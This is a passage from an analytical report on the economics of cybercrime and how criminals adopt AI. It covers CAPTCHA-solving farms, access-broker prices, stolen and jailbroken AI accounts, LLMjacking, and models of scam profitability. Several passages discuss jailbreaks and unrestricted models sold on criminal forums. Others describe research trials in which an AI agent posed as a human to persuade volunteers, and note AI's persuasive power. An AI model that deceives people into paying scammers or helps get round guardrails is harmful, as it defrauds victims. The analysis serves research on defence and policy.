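Software can cost more than human workers, even though solving one more puzzle costs almost nothing, because someone has to write the program and it stops working when the website changes its puzzles. Motoyama and colleagues assumed that a program costing $10,000 would solve 30% of puzzles, while workers charged 50 cents per 1,000. The program would become cheaper only after more than 65 million attempts, about 20 million of them successful. After news of a program written to solve reCaptcha's puzzles came out in December 2009, reCaptcha changed them within six weeks.

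Mistakes also made software easier to detect. Many forums blocked an internet address after five to seven wrong answers. If a forum allowed five, a program that was right 30% of the time would solve about two puzzles before being blocked, while workers who were right 87% of the time would solve about 33. A website could also infer from an overall drop in the share of correct answers that someone was using software and that it should change the puzzles. The owner of one service that used human workers had tried automation and called it "a big waste of time".

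Workers could handle a new type of puzzle without anyone writing a new program. They were also getting cheaper, as employers shifted hiring from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Wages fell from as much as $10 per 1,000 puzzles in 2007 to 50 or 75 cents in 2010. Xrumer's developer eventually added a connection to human puzzle-solving services in August 2009, so customers could use software for easy puzzles and people for the rest.

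Services kept selling human CAPTCHA solving long after the study. Antigate, one of the cheapest, was charging 70 cents to $1 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs, according to Boing Boing's *Virtual sweatshops versus CAPTCHAs* (2012). Krebs on Security (2012) predicted that the puzzles would remain ineffective as long as people were willing to solve them for pennies a day.

AI soon became much better at reading. In 2014 Google reported that its system could solve the hardest distorted-text puzzles with 99.8% accuracy, and the company began to rely more on how visitors behaved on a website. But human solving farms were still operating about seven years later, when an investigator at the security company F5 took a job at one for *I Was a Human CAPTCHA Solver*, published around 2021. The investigator's account does not show how much of the market the farms had kept.

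The old reasons for preferring workers may now be weakening. A general-purpose model that can interpret almost any picture doesn't need $10,000 of new programming whenever a website changes its puzzles. But to match a service that charges $1 per 1,000 puzzles, it must cost no more than a tenth of a cent per solved puzzle, including the cost of failed attempts. It must also get past checks that don't involve reading. Managers of the scam compounds faced much the same choice between AI models and trafficked workers.

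### Capabilities that criminals passed over

A history that covers only successful tools makes adoption look more likely than it is. Rowhammer is a counterexample. In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that repeatedly reading the same part of a memory chip could change data stored next to it. The following year, a Google team used the effect to turn an ordinary program's limited access into full control of a computer. No well-known criminal campaign has relied on it since.

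Rowhammer was impressive, but it improved a step that wasn't holding attackers back. Whether the attack works depends on the type of memory chip, and the attacker must already be able to run a program on the victim's computer. An attacker who can do that can usually gain full control more easily with a stolen password or a known software flaw.

Young and Yung also say that most attacks in their field are secret ways to steal information, which researchers have fully described but the world has largely ignored. They expect this to continue until a large attack becomes public. They could be right, since ransomware took about 20 years to get worldwide attention. But criminals may also have not needed these methods because ordinary password theft worked well enough. It is hard to tell, because successful thefts of this kind might go unnoticed.

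### Gaps and causes compared

| Tool | First working version | Mass criminal use | Gap | What closed the gap, or kept it open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware against individuals | 1989, or 1996 for a sound design | 2013 | 24 or 17 years | Bitcoin, a huge botnet and better encryption |
| Ransomware against organisations | Winter 2015 | 2017–2019 | 2–3 years | Larger ransoms, a proven example and weaker returns from bank fraud |
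| Exploit kits | 2006 | About 2012 | About 6 years | Rental and regular updates |
| Banking malware (Zeus) | 2007 | About 2010 | About 3 years | Ready-made kits, with help to run them |
| Phishing kits | Mid-1990s, as phishing by hand | Mid-2000s | About 10 years | Ready-made web pages |
| Denial-of-service attacks | 2000 or earlier | Early 2010s | 10 years or more | Rental through booters |
| Human CAPTCHA solving | 2006 | 2009–2010 | 3–4 years | Low wages and services that spam programs could use directly |
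| Software for difficult CAPTCHAs | 2009 | Still a niche in 2010 | – | Websites changed the puzzles, and workers were cheaper |
| Rowhammer | 2014 | None known | 12 years so far | Easier methods were available |

The long gaps mostly suggest that business problems hold crime back. Extortionists needed a way to reach victims and collect from them, and booters and kits needed people willing to run a service. Gpcode and Blackhole are partial exceptions, because better technical skill would have helped both. The length of a gap also depends on the starting date. Counting from 2009, by which time criminals had both strong encryption and Bitcoin, ransomware took only four years to make a lot of money.

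Criminals copied a method much faster once it was clearly profitable. The major gangs arrived two or three years after SamSam, which fits a sudden switch but not the idea that the old method must collapse first. Gradual growth has the least support in these cases, though histories of famous tools are likely to miss small increases in crime. The evidence for it is the yearly rise in ransomware strains and the survival of cheap ransomware.

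Criminal use of AI is unlikely to take 17 years to spread, as ransomware did, because much of what ransomware depended on already exists. A criminal who uses AI for extortion today can collect payment in cryptocurrency, buy access from a broker and hire a launderer. The spread of attacks on organisations is therefore a better guide, and it suggests a delay of a few years after someone shows that a method is profitable. If AI only improves methods of breaking in, the delay could be much longer, as it has been for Rowhammer.

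A general-purpose model also differs from every tool in the table in that legitimate companies pay to improve it. Blackhole's author had to buy new exploits out of profits, and a CAPTCHA-solving program was useless once the puzzle changed. A gang using a commercial model gets a better one every few months without paying for the research, although the company can close the gang's account. So a gang that tested AI and rejected it may be relying on an outdated result.

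Frequent improvement can also be a reason to wait if a group has to rebuild its methods around each new model. In the earlier example, learning to use the AI tool cost a group $8,000 in lost profit. If the group lost that much again every three months, the tool would need to earn about $615 a week more than the old method, which would raise the switching threshold from 0.8% to about 0.92%. A new model that raised the success rate from 0.8% to 1% would more than make up for this.

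## What underground prices say about which skills are scarce

Criminals often buy what they cannot do themselves, and the price is a clue to how many other people can do it. If a step costs $20, an AI model that performs it saves a criminal only $20. If suppliers can demand thousands of dollars or a large share of the ransom, probably few people can do the job, so an AI model that could do it would matter much more.

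Van Wegberg (2020), in *Outsourcing Cybercrime*, treats each step of a crime as something the criminal can either make or buy. Buying is easiest when the step has become a commodity, meaning that sellers' offers differ only in price. Denial-of-service attacks became a commodity years ago. A customer names a website and pays about $20 or more, without needing to talk to the seller.

### How a price can mislead

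Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio of Microsoft, in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), questioned reports that criminals were trading stolen data worth huge sums in public chat channels. They asked why anyone would sell something valuable for very little. Suppose a seller asks $20 for the login to a bank account holding $2,000 (both figures are invented). Either the seller is lying, or getting the money out is so hard that the login is worth only about $20. A low price for stolen data can therefore be evidence that a later step, cash-out, is the bottleneck.

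Cheating also distorts prices. If half the sellers take the money and deliver nothing, buyers spend an average of $1,000 for each $500 product that works. Buyers who expect to be cheated offer less, which gives sellers with good products a reason to go elsewhere. Herley and Florêncio argue that criminals who trust one another avoid the problem by forming gangs. This leaves the public channels with newcomers, the people who cheat them, and goods that are easy to steal but hard to turn into money.

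Van Wegberg notes that later markets added customer reviews like those on eBay. In *Plug and Prey?* (2018), he and his colleagues studied eight anonymous markets that operated between 2011 and 2017. Most parts of a cybercrime were on sale somewhere, but buyers often had little choice and sales were modest. The researchers cautiously estimated that cybercrime products brought in at least $15 million over the whole period, a little more than half of what CryptoLocker supposedly made in two months. Cash-out products had the most listings and the highest revenue. Negotiating with a victim or managing a team is hard to sell as a standard product, so these skills may have no posted price even if they are very valuable.

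Average asking prices can also mislead. The security company Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) reports that the average asking price for access to a hacked organisation rose from $2,726 to $113,275 in a year. Rapid7 concluded that brokers were going after larger organisations and had become greedier, but it had also added two forums to its sample. One of them, DarkForums, had by far the highest prices. It supplied 221 of the 530 listings, so its average must have been roughly $260,000 if every listing had a price. Rapid7 describes DarkForums as fairly open to newcomers and selling low- to mid-tier access, so it is hard to believe that buyers paid anything close to that.

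Typical prices are much lower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reports that 39% of access sales in Rapid7's data for late 2024 were for $500 to $1,000. The security company Cyberint put most of that year's listings between $500 and $3,000. Dark Reading's *Average Cost to Buy Access to a Compromised Company* reports that an older survey by the intelligence firm KELA found a typical price of $1,000 but an average of $5,400, because access to a few large firms cost much more.

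A posted price can also be a small part of the deal. Volkov, the broker in the Yanluowang case, took $1,000 up front but more than $256,000 as a share of the ransoms, so a record of up-front prices would leave out almost all of his income. Rapid7 found that sellers on RAMP, an invitation-only Russian forum, also offered to share revenue.

### Prices and shares in 2025 and 2026

The access prices below come from ZeroFox's *The Role of Initial Access Brokers in Ransomware Operations* (2026) and from figures that the crime-prevention firm Darkweb IQ supplied for Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). The security company ESET reported the rental price of Lumma Stealer, which collects saved passwords from infected computers, in May 2025. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported the price of RaccoonO365, a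 service that imitates Microsoft login pages, in September 2025. The price of deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people, comes from Group-IB, a security company that monitors criminal forums.

| What the criminal buys | Price or share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic access to a company network | $100–$2,000 | 2026 | ZeroFox |
| Access of all kinds, average | $439 | Early 2026 | Chainalysis |
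| Administrator control of a company's Windows network, average | $8,167 | 2026 | ZeroFox |
| Access to a very large or critical organisation | $50,000–$100,000 or more | 2026 | ZeroFox |
| Password-stealing malware (Lumma) | $250–$1,000 a month | 2025 | ESET |
| Phishing service (RaccoonO365) | $355 for 30 days | 2025 | Cloudflare |
| Fake trading platform for a scam | A little over $200 | 2025 | Gressel and colleagues |
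| Deepfake video | $5–$50 | 2025 or later | Group-IB |
| An affiliate's work in a ransomware attack (Qilin) | 80–85% of the ransom | 2025 | Europol |

Malware and phishing pages do not look scarce. Even the most expensive monthly plan for Lumma costs about 0.3% of the median ransom that Coveware recorded in the last quarter of 2025, which was $325,000. An AI model that wrote equally good malware for free would hardly change a successful gang's profit.

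Access brokers also receive little money compared with ransomware groups. Chainalysis traced at least $14 million to brokers in 2025, equal to about 1.7% of the $820 million it traced to ransomware groups. The comparison is rough because some buyers of access are not extortionists, brokers buy from one another, and many ransomware groups break in without a broker.

Even $14 million is more than the known offers can account for. ZeroFox counted 1,952 public listings in 2025, and Darkweb IQ counted 8,873 private offers. The average asking price that year was about $671, according to SANS, a security training organisation. If every offer had sold at that price, brokers would have made about $7.3 million. Resale between brokers could make up some of the difference. The rest may come from shares of ransoms, like Volkov's, or from expensive deals that outsiders didn't see, as Herley and Florêncio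 would expect.

### Which steps look scarce

A price is more informative when compared with what the step is worth to the buyer. The ransomware model by Murray and colleagues allows a rough comparison. Without AI, it assumes a 60% chance of breaking in, a 70% chance of then gaining administrator rights, and a 6.4% chance of completing every technical step. It assumes that 30% of victims pay once those steps are complete, with an average payment of $550,000. A gang that buys access skips the first step, and one that buys administrator control skips the first two.

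| Starting point | Chance of a ransom | Average income per attempt | Added income | Added price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing bought | 1.9% | $10,600 | – | – |
| Basic access | 3.2% | $17,600 | $7,000 | $439 |
| Administrator control | 4.6% | $25,100 | $7,500 | About $7,700 |

Each step adds about the same income, but the gang pays only 6% of the break-in's value and roughly the full value of administrator control. We would expect this if many people can break in and far fewer can take over a whole network. The close match in the last row is partly luck. The percentages are expert guesses, the prices cover companies of all sizes, and sellers may obtain administrator control more often at companies that would pay larger ransoms. The calculation also ignores the work that a purchase saves. Still, the result for basic access would change only if its true price were more than ten times the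 price used here.

The affiliates' 80–85% share suggests that people who can carry out an attack are scarcer than the software and services the platform provides for the other 15–20%. An affiliate's share also has to cover access, wages, laundering and the risk of prison, so only part of it is a reward for skill. LockBit also demands a deposit from new affiliates, which suggests that platforms have more applicants than people they trust enough to work with.

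The growth of Chinese-language laundering networks suggests that criminals can find a launderer more easily than before. These networks were using almost 1,800 cryptocurrency wallets in 2025, up from only a few some years earlier, according to Bloomberg Government. They processed about a fifth of illicit cryptocurrency over five years. However, these figures measure the volume of laundering, and only launderers' fees would show whether the service is still scarce.

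A step can also be essential even though it is cheap to buy. Corsin Camichel, who founded the ransomware tracker eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that targeting access brokers and shared tools seems to be the best way to put pressure on ransomware. A low price shows that one more supplier, human or AI, would add little, but it doesn't measure how much the police could disrupt ransomware by removing most of the existing suppliers.

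### What AI costs a criminal

Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, analysed about 4,000 entries from criminal forums, markets and Telegram channels. Mentions of AI-powered tools rose from 38 in December to 1,486 in February (Muncaster 2026, in *Infosecurity Europe*, reporting a talk by Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser). Mentions measure how much people advertised and discussed these tools, which may be very different from how many they bought.

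Kaiser divided the products into four groups:

- language models without restrictions, such as WormGPT
- deepfakes for impersonating people and passing identity checks
- AI built into malware and other working systems, including a call centre that handles 25 languages and adds background office noise
- stolen accounts and jailbroken versions of ordinary AI services

Most of the offers were stolen or jailbroken services, which were also the cheapest. Stolen ChatGPT accounts started at 10 cents. Criminals were also looking for pirated copies of a deepfake tool that its seller claims gets past identity checks 92% of the time. This is stronger evidence of demand, because few people would go to that trouble for a product they thought was worthless.

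Unrestricted models cost more. Group-IB found at least three sellers who run such models on their own machines and charge $30 to $200 a month. It thinks they probably have more than 1,000 customers in total. At 1,000 customers, their combined income would be at most $2.4 million a year, about a sixth of what access brokers received in 2025. Such a small market fits the disappointment with "Dark AI" that Hughes and colleagues found among forum users.

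Criminals can often get a better model for less by stealing access to one. In September 2026 John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the Financial Times that sellers were offering Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at discounts of up to 97%, according to 龙玥 (Long Yue)'s Chinese-language account of the interview, *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company bans the account.

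An agent that works all day can use far more computing than a subscription allows, so some criminals steal the keys that companies use to buy AI by volume. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that one seller, Jet Night, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, and that Google believes it relies on stolen keys. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day. The average gang in the model by Murray and colleagues takes in about $5,750 a day, so it could not afford such use at full price, but stolen keys would give it access until the victim noticed.

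Criminals who use open-weight models avoid bans but need hardware and somebody who can run the models. If a suitable computer cost $10,000 and lasted two years (invented figures), it would cost about $420 a month before electricity, seven times as much as Jet Night. A lone criminal would have little reason to buy one, while a seller could spread the cost over many customers. Hultquist says some groups avoid the expense by running their own models on hacked company cloud servers, though this takes more skill than opening a chatbot.

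In July 2026 Axios reported that three barriers to criminal use of AI were starting to fall: restricted access, high costs and little incentive to change tactics. The prices support the claim that the first two are falling. Giving every member of a ten-person ransomware group a $200 monthly subscription would cost $24,000 a year, about 1% of the $2.1 million in revenue that the model predicts for the group. The same subscription would take a much larger share of income from someone earning a few hundred dollars a week from machine-written websites. But Aaron Walton of the security company Expel told Axios that hackers still preferred Claude and ChatGPT to open-weight models because open-weight models require expertise and computing power.

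Low prices don't show whether criminals have enough reason to change their methods. Insiders at the scam compounds said that paying for a model cost more than trafficked labour, but they were speaking in 2025 or earlier, and what their bosses would pay now may differ from ordinary subscription prices. If the compounds still use workers to court victims after cheap stolen access becomes common, cost was probably not the main obstacle to using models instead.

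### Prices as a measure of guardrails

Hughes and colleagues suggest that the prices criminals pay for restricted outputs could measure how well guardrails work. If anyone could get a model to produce them, nobody would pay much more for them than for ordinary answers. A large, lasting price difference would mean that bypassing the guardrails took scarce skill or a lot of effort.

In the prices above, stolen ordinary accounts start at 10 cents and unrestricted models at $30 a month, but the products differ in more than their restrictions. The stolen account may soon stop working, the unrestricted model may be much less capable, and either seller may be cheating the buyer. A fairer comparison would use the same model with and without its restrictions, and count only purchases that delivered what the seller promised.

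It would also have to account for how long a purchase lasts. Suppose a jailbreak costs $50 and works for five weeks, or $10 a week. If the AI company improves its guardrails so that the next one lasts only a week, the posted price may still be $50, but the buyer pays five times as much per week. Forum users' complaints about short-lived jailbreaks suggest this effect could be large.

Without sales figures, a low price could mean either that guardrails are easy to get around or that few criminals want what they block. The free versions that Kaiser found are even harder to interpret, because a seller might give away a worthless product, or a good one to attract customers for a paid version.

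### Is AI making initial access cheaper?

McArdle, the TrendAI researcher, told a conference in Dublin on 11 November 2026 that AI would devalue the market for initial access. He pointed to Artex, an AI framework that quickly finds and exploits software flaws (Coker, 2026, *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following "Stagnant" Few Years*). If ransomware groups can break in easily, they have less reason to pay a broker for access. McArdle expects brokers to start selling privilege escalation, which turns an ordinary user's access into an administrator's.

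The average price in Darkweb IQ's data was already falling, from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. That is a drop of 69%, or about a third a year. Darkweb IQ told Chainalysis that AI-assisted tools had contributed, along with automated break-ins and a large supply of passwords stolen by malware like Lumma. If prices kept falling at the same rate, the average would be about $300 in early 2027 and $200 a year later. The forecast therefore has to predict a faster fall than this to be distinguishable from the existing trend.

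ZeroFox's *2027 Threat Forecast* also reports that the average price of access fell from $1,427 to below $500 by the third quarter of 2026. This is probably not independent confirmation, because Chainalysis gives the same starting figure. ZeroFox describes it as the average for lower-tier access, whereas Chainalysis presents it as the average for all access. The difference matters, since an overall average can fall simply because brokers shift to selling access to smaller companies.

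That explanation seems to account for little of the fall. ZeroFox found that companies with revenue of at least $100 million made up 38.1% of listings in 2023 and 30.6% in 2025, and that high-value access sells for about 2.5 times as much as lower-tier access. If the same ratio applies to large and small companies, the drop in large companies' share of listings would have lowered the average price by only about 7%.

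The number of offers is harder to interpret. The two companies' counts may overlap, and Darkweb IQ's figures end in January 2026.

| Quarter | Public listings (ZeroFox) | Private offers (Darkweb IQ) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 620 | 1,881 |
| Q2 2025 | 449 | 2,591 |
| Q3 2025 | 425 | 2,594 |
| Q4 2025 | 458 | 1,807 |
| Q1 2026 | 370 | 675 in January alone |

ZeroFox thinks the public listings fell mainly because police seizures pushed brokers into private channels. Police seized the XSS forum in July 2025 and RAMP in January 2026, according to *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (Pogorelec, 2026). Private offers rose by 38% in the second quarter of 2025 as public listings fell, but they peaked in June, before the XSS seizure. By the last quarter, both were lower than at the start of the year.

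Meanwhile, ransomware and extortion groups claimed more victims. ZeroFox counted about 718 a month through October 2026, up from 573 a month in 2025. More victims with fewer visible offers could mean that groups are breaking in themselves, as ZeroFox thinks some are, or that brokers are selling through channels neither company can see. A lower price for basic access would fit several explanations, so a useful test has to look at other changes too.

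| Possible cause | Basic access price | Offers | Attacks | Price of administrator control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps brokers break in | Falls | Rise | Rise or stay flat | Holds |
| AI lets ransomware groups break in for themselves | Falls | Fall | Rise | Holds |
| AI can also take over whole networks | Falls | Rise or fall | Rise | Falls |
| Extortion becomes less profitable | Falls | Fall | Fall | Falls |
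| Brokers hide their best offers | Posted average falls | Visible offers fall | Unchanged | Harder to observe |

McArdle's argument depends mostly on the second row. So far, the price of administrator control is consistent with that argument. ZeroFox's average was $8,167 in May 2026 and about $8,000 in the forecast for 2027, though the later figure may be the earlier one rounded. Brokers may also have begun the predicted change before AI made it necessary. In Rapid7's data for late 2025, 32.1% of listings that stated a privilege level offered administrator control of a network. Ordinary user access was less dominant than a year earlier, but the added forums make that comparison unreliable too.

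Comparing prices by how brokers gained access would help separate the effect of AI from other causes. Artex works by exploiting flaws, so access gained through flaws should lose value faster than access gained with stolen passwords. If both fell equally, a glut of passwords or weaker demand would better explain the drop. An average price for basic access well below $300 in early 2027, with administrator control still near $8,000 and attacks still rising, would support McArdle's forecast. The forecast would look wrong if basic access still cost $400 or more at the end of 2027 despite wide use of tools like Artex.

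Brokers' income is a check that does not depend on visible listings. Chainalysis found that ransom payments and claimed victims tended to rise in the 30 days after brokers received unusually large sums. If ransomware groups came to rely on AI to break in, that link should weaken, and brokers' income should fall below its 2025 level of $14 million even as attacks increased.

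## How scammers profit from methods that almost always fail

Most people who receive a scam message ignore it, and most of those who reply never pay. Scammers can still profit because sending a message costs them almost nothing. Talking to the people who reply is more expensive because it has always taken human time, and AI could reduce this cost the most.

### One sale for every 12 million emails

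In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale by infiltrating Storm, a botnet that sent spam. Storm's operators passed instructions to the infected computers through intermediary machines. The researchers ran eight of these intermediaries and changed the links in the spam so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the criminals' website.

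One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Visitors could fill a shopping basket but saw an error message when they tried to check out. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale. Two other campaigns tried to spread Storm itself by telling people that they needed a program to view an electronic postcard. The researchers replaced that program with one that did nothing except report back when somebody ran it.

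| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails addressed | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Emails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Sales, or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Emails per success | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

Most of the emails failed before anyone could read them. Mail servers rejected about three quarters of them, and at the big providers, spam filters caught nearly all the rest. Of the pharmacy emails sent to the researchers' test accounts, about one in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox and none reached a Hotmail inbox.

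The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. The researchers could see only about 1.5% of Storm, so they scaled up this figure and estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign took in around $7,000 a day. If it had run without breaks, it would have made about $3.5 million a year. The spammers probably kept half of that as commission.

Anyone who had paid someone else to send these emails would have lost money. The going rate was a little under $80 per million emails, and the commission was about $49 a sale, so breaking even would have required one sale per 600,000 emails. The actual rate was one per 12 million. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably advertising the pharmacy for themselves. In that case, their main cost was the wages of two or three good programmers, and even this low success rate was enough for them.

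The researchers warn against applying their rates to other campaigns, and 28 sales is a very small sample. Even so, visitors were much more likely to run a free program than to try to spend money. About 8% of visitors to the postcard sites ran the program, while only 0.3% of visitors to the pharmacy tried to buy something.

### Why an unconvincing story can pay

A pharmacy customer places the order without help, but many scams need a long conversation. In the best-known example, a stranger emails about a fortune stuck in West Africa, offers a share and then asks for fees to release the money. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asks why the senders name a country that many people associate with scams. On one website that collects these emails, 51% of them mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries.

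Herley's answer begins with the cost of false positives, people who reply and take up the scammer's time but never pay. Let *d* be the share of people who would pay, *C* the cost of a conversation that leads nowhere, and *G* the profit from a victim after all costs. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

*d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*)

If a conversation costs $20 and a victim pays $2,000, *G* is $1,980 and *d* must be above 1%, which is also the break-even success rate.

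A scammer can do better by being selective. Nobody can know in advance who will pay, but a person's job or the way they write can hint at it. Stricter selection wastes less time on people who won't pay, but it also rejects some who would have.

Herley gives the example of a scammer who gains nine times as much from a victim as a failed attempt costs. Shown one person who would pay and one who wouldn't, this scammer can tell which is which 90% of the time. If 10% of the population would pay, the scammer profits most by pursuing about 82% of them and 18% of everyone else. If only 1% would pay, the scammer should pursue just 34% of them and 1.3% of everyone else, because false positives are much more common relative to true positives. Cutting the number of potential victims to a tenth therefore cuts the number of actual victims to about a twenty-fourth.

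Scammers therefore need to be most selective when victims are rarest, and Herley thinks the silly story is how they select. Most people laugh and delete the email, so the scammer spends no effort on them. The few who reply are unusually likely to pay. A more believable email would attract more victims, but it would also draw replies from so many people who would never pay that the scammer would earn less.

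Herley describes the ideal victim as gullible. flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a blog post responding to the paper, cites earlier research in which the victims were mainly well-educated people such as professors, doctors and bankers. Herley's model is consistent with such victims, because it assumes only that people who answer a strange story pay more often than people who answer an ordinary one. But Herley did not test this assumption by comparing the profits from different emails, and scammers may mention Nigeria simply because they copy one another.

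### When a conversation costs 20 cents

Suppose AI cuts the cost of a conversation from $20 to $0.20. For a scam that takes $2,000 from each victim, the share of replies that must lead to a payment for the scammer to break even falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000. It can then be worth talking to people who were previously too unlikely to pay, so the scammer has less reason to put them off with a silly story.

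In this invented example, a scammer can send a million people either a plausible story or a less plausible one. The plausible story gets ten times as many replies, but each reply is a quarter as likely to lead to a payment.

| Story | Replies | Victims | Income | Profit at $20 a conversation | Profit at $0.20 a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible | 1,000 | 20 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $39,800 |
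| Plausible | 10,000 | 50 | $100,000 | −$100,000 | $98,000 |

The plausible story finds more victims, but it loses a lot of money if scammers use human labour to handle the replies. If they use AI at 20 cents a conversation, the plausible story earns more than twice as much as the implausible one. It brings 9,000 extra replies and $60,000 of extra income, so it becomes the better choice once a conversation costs less than about $6.67.

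Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that criminals who target the general public must either keep costs low as they reach more people or find the right victims efficiently. An implausible story is one way to find those victims. When each conversation costs less, a scammer can choose victims less accurately and still profit.

The AI could talk to all 10,000 people who answered the plausible story and pass the most promising 500 to human scammers, whose work would still cost $20 per respondent. If those 500 included 45 of the 50 people who would pay, the profit would be $78,000, almost four times what the scammer earned using the implausible story and only human labor. The scam compounds already divide the work in a similar way.

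Lower costs also help scammers survive bad luck. Herley considers a scammer who starts with $10,000, spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts. The scammer has a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At 20 cents an attempt, the same budget would pay for 50,000 attempts, enough to expect about 50 victims. The extra victims would also help with what Herley calls a Catch-22, in which scammers must find many victims to learn how to recognise them but can't afford to find many until they have learned.

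AI would weaken the defence of wasting scammers' time. Volunteers known as scam-baiters do this deliberately, and Herley suggests creating false positives to make scams unprofitable. A hundred fake replies would cost a human-run scam $2,000, as much as it takes from a real victim, but would cost an AI-run scam only $20.

All these gains depend on scammers being able to collect from the extra victims. If the group in the table could collect from only 20 people, the plausible story would earn $38,000 with AI, slightly less than the implausible one. A group that couldn't collect from any more people would benefit from a more convincing story only if the story also attracted richer victims.

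The 20-cent figure is most realistic for a short exchange. A courtship lasting weeks costs more because the AI agent has to reread its instructions and a record of the relationship as the conversation goes on. This helps explain why insiders at the compounds could still describe trafficked labour as cheaper than AI.

### How persuasive AI is in experiments

Cheap AI conversation would be of little use to scammers if it put people off. In the week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues, the AI agent got more volunteers to install an app than the human partners did. Volunteers also trusted the agent more and sent it 70–80% of their messages, and one described talking to it as "almost addictive". However, the trial had only 22 volunteers, and the difference in installations was about six people.

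The agent's mistakes did it little harm. It sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself again, but apologizing for being forgetful was enough. Some volunteers wondered whether they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them decided they weren't. Forgetfulness is believable in a friend, so this kind of error may not even cause the attempt to fail.

When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified it. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, since oddities that the volunteers had explained away now looked like obvious signs. The result also suggests that the agent succeeded partly because nobody expected an AI, so a public that expects one might be harder to fool.

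The trial could not measure how many people would have ignored the agent's first message, because volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. A real scammer loses many people at the start, so an agent that often succeeds with people who have promised to keep talking could still fail with almost everyone a scammer contacts.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran much larger experiments. In the one that involved real money, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after an online conversation. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 professional canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years. A control group had a conversation that was not about giving.

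Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Most of the 2,888 participants were willing to give something anyway, so the AI's advantage came more from larger donations than from additional donors. The AI increased the share who gave by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did.

The other experiments measured changes in people's views on political issues, and they help explain why AI was so persuasive. AI beat even elite debaters, largely by making more factual claims. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

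A scammer's AI would often need similar limits, because writing 300 words in a second would arouse suspicion that it isn't human. The agent in the romance-baiting trial wrote short messages and waited before replying. It still did better than its human partners, though they were much less experienced than champion debaters. Even an AI that is only as persuasive as a skilled person would make scams more profitable if it were much cheaper.

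Hackenburg and colleagues also found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt the partner had lied. AI's tendency to make things up, a serious fault in many legitimate uses, may therefore hinder a scammer very little at this stage.

### From persuasion to stolen money

Neither experiment shows how much money scammers could steal with AI. The donors gave a real charity part of a bonus they had just received. Someone moving their savings has far more to lose and more reason to check the story, and often has a family member or bank employee who may object. Even if AI tripled the number of people who agreed to pay, the amount stolen would triple only if those people were as likely to follow through as earlier victims and had as much money.

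Persuasion may also wear off. About four and a half months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants another chance to donate and could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. This would hardly matter for a one-off scam, because the effect has to last only until the payment is irreversible. It would matter more for a romance-baiting scam, in which the victim has to stay convinced through weeks of messages and repeated payments.

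AI that writes better messages does not give scammers more mules, the people who receive stolen money and pass it on. Even a completely convinced victim needs somewhere to send the money. Herley counts an attack as a failure if a criminal steals a bank password but can't move the money out permanently, and notes that emptying accounts requires recruiting and managing mules.

Suppose each receiving account costs $500 and the bank closes it after one payment. The group then keeps $1,500 from a victim who pays $2,000. At 20 cents a conversation, it would need one reply in 7,500 to lead to a payment to break even, instead of one in 10,000, so the scam would remain very profitable. But defrauding anyone with less than $500 would lose money, however cheap the conversation, and the group could not collect from more victims than it had accounts.

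If banks' fraud checks stopped half of all payments to scammers, a scam that spent $20 on each conversation would need one person in 50 to try to pay, instead of one in 100. Many scams could not reach that rate. An AI-run scam that spent 20 cents on each conversation would need only one in 5,000. The checks would halve the income of both scams, but they would be much less likely to make the AI-run scam unprofitable.

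Scammers can avoid some of these checks by asking for cryptocurrency. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), cryptocurrency scams in the United States accounted for a record $11.36 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. A bank may still question a customer who is sending savings to a cryptocurrency exchange, but it cannot reverse a transfer that has reached a scammer's wallet.

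### Suspicion and competition in romance fraud

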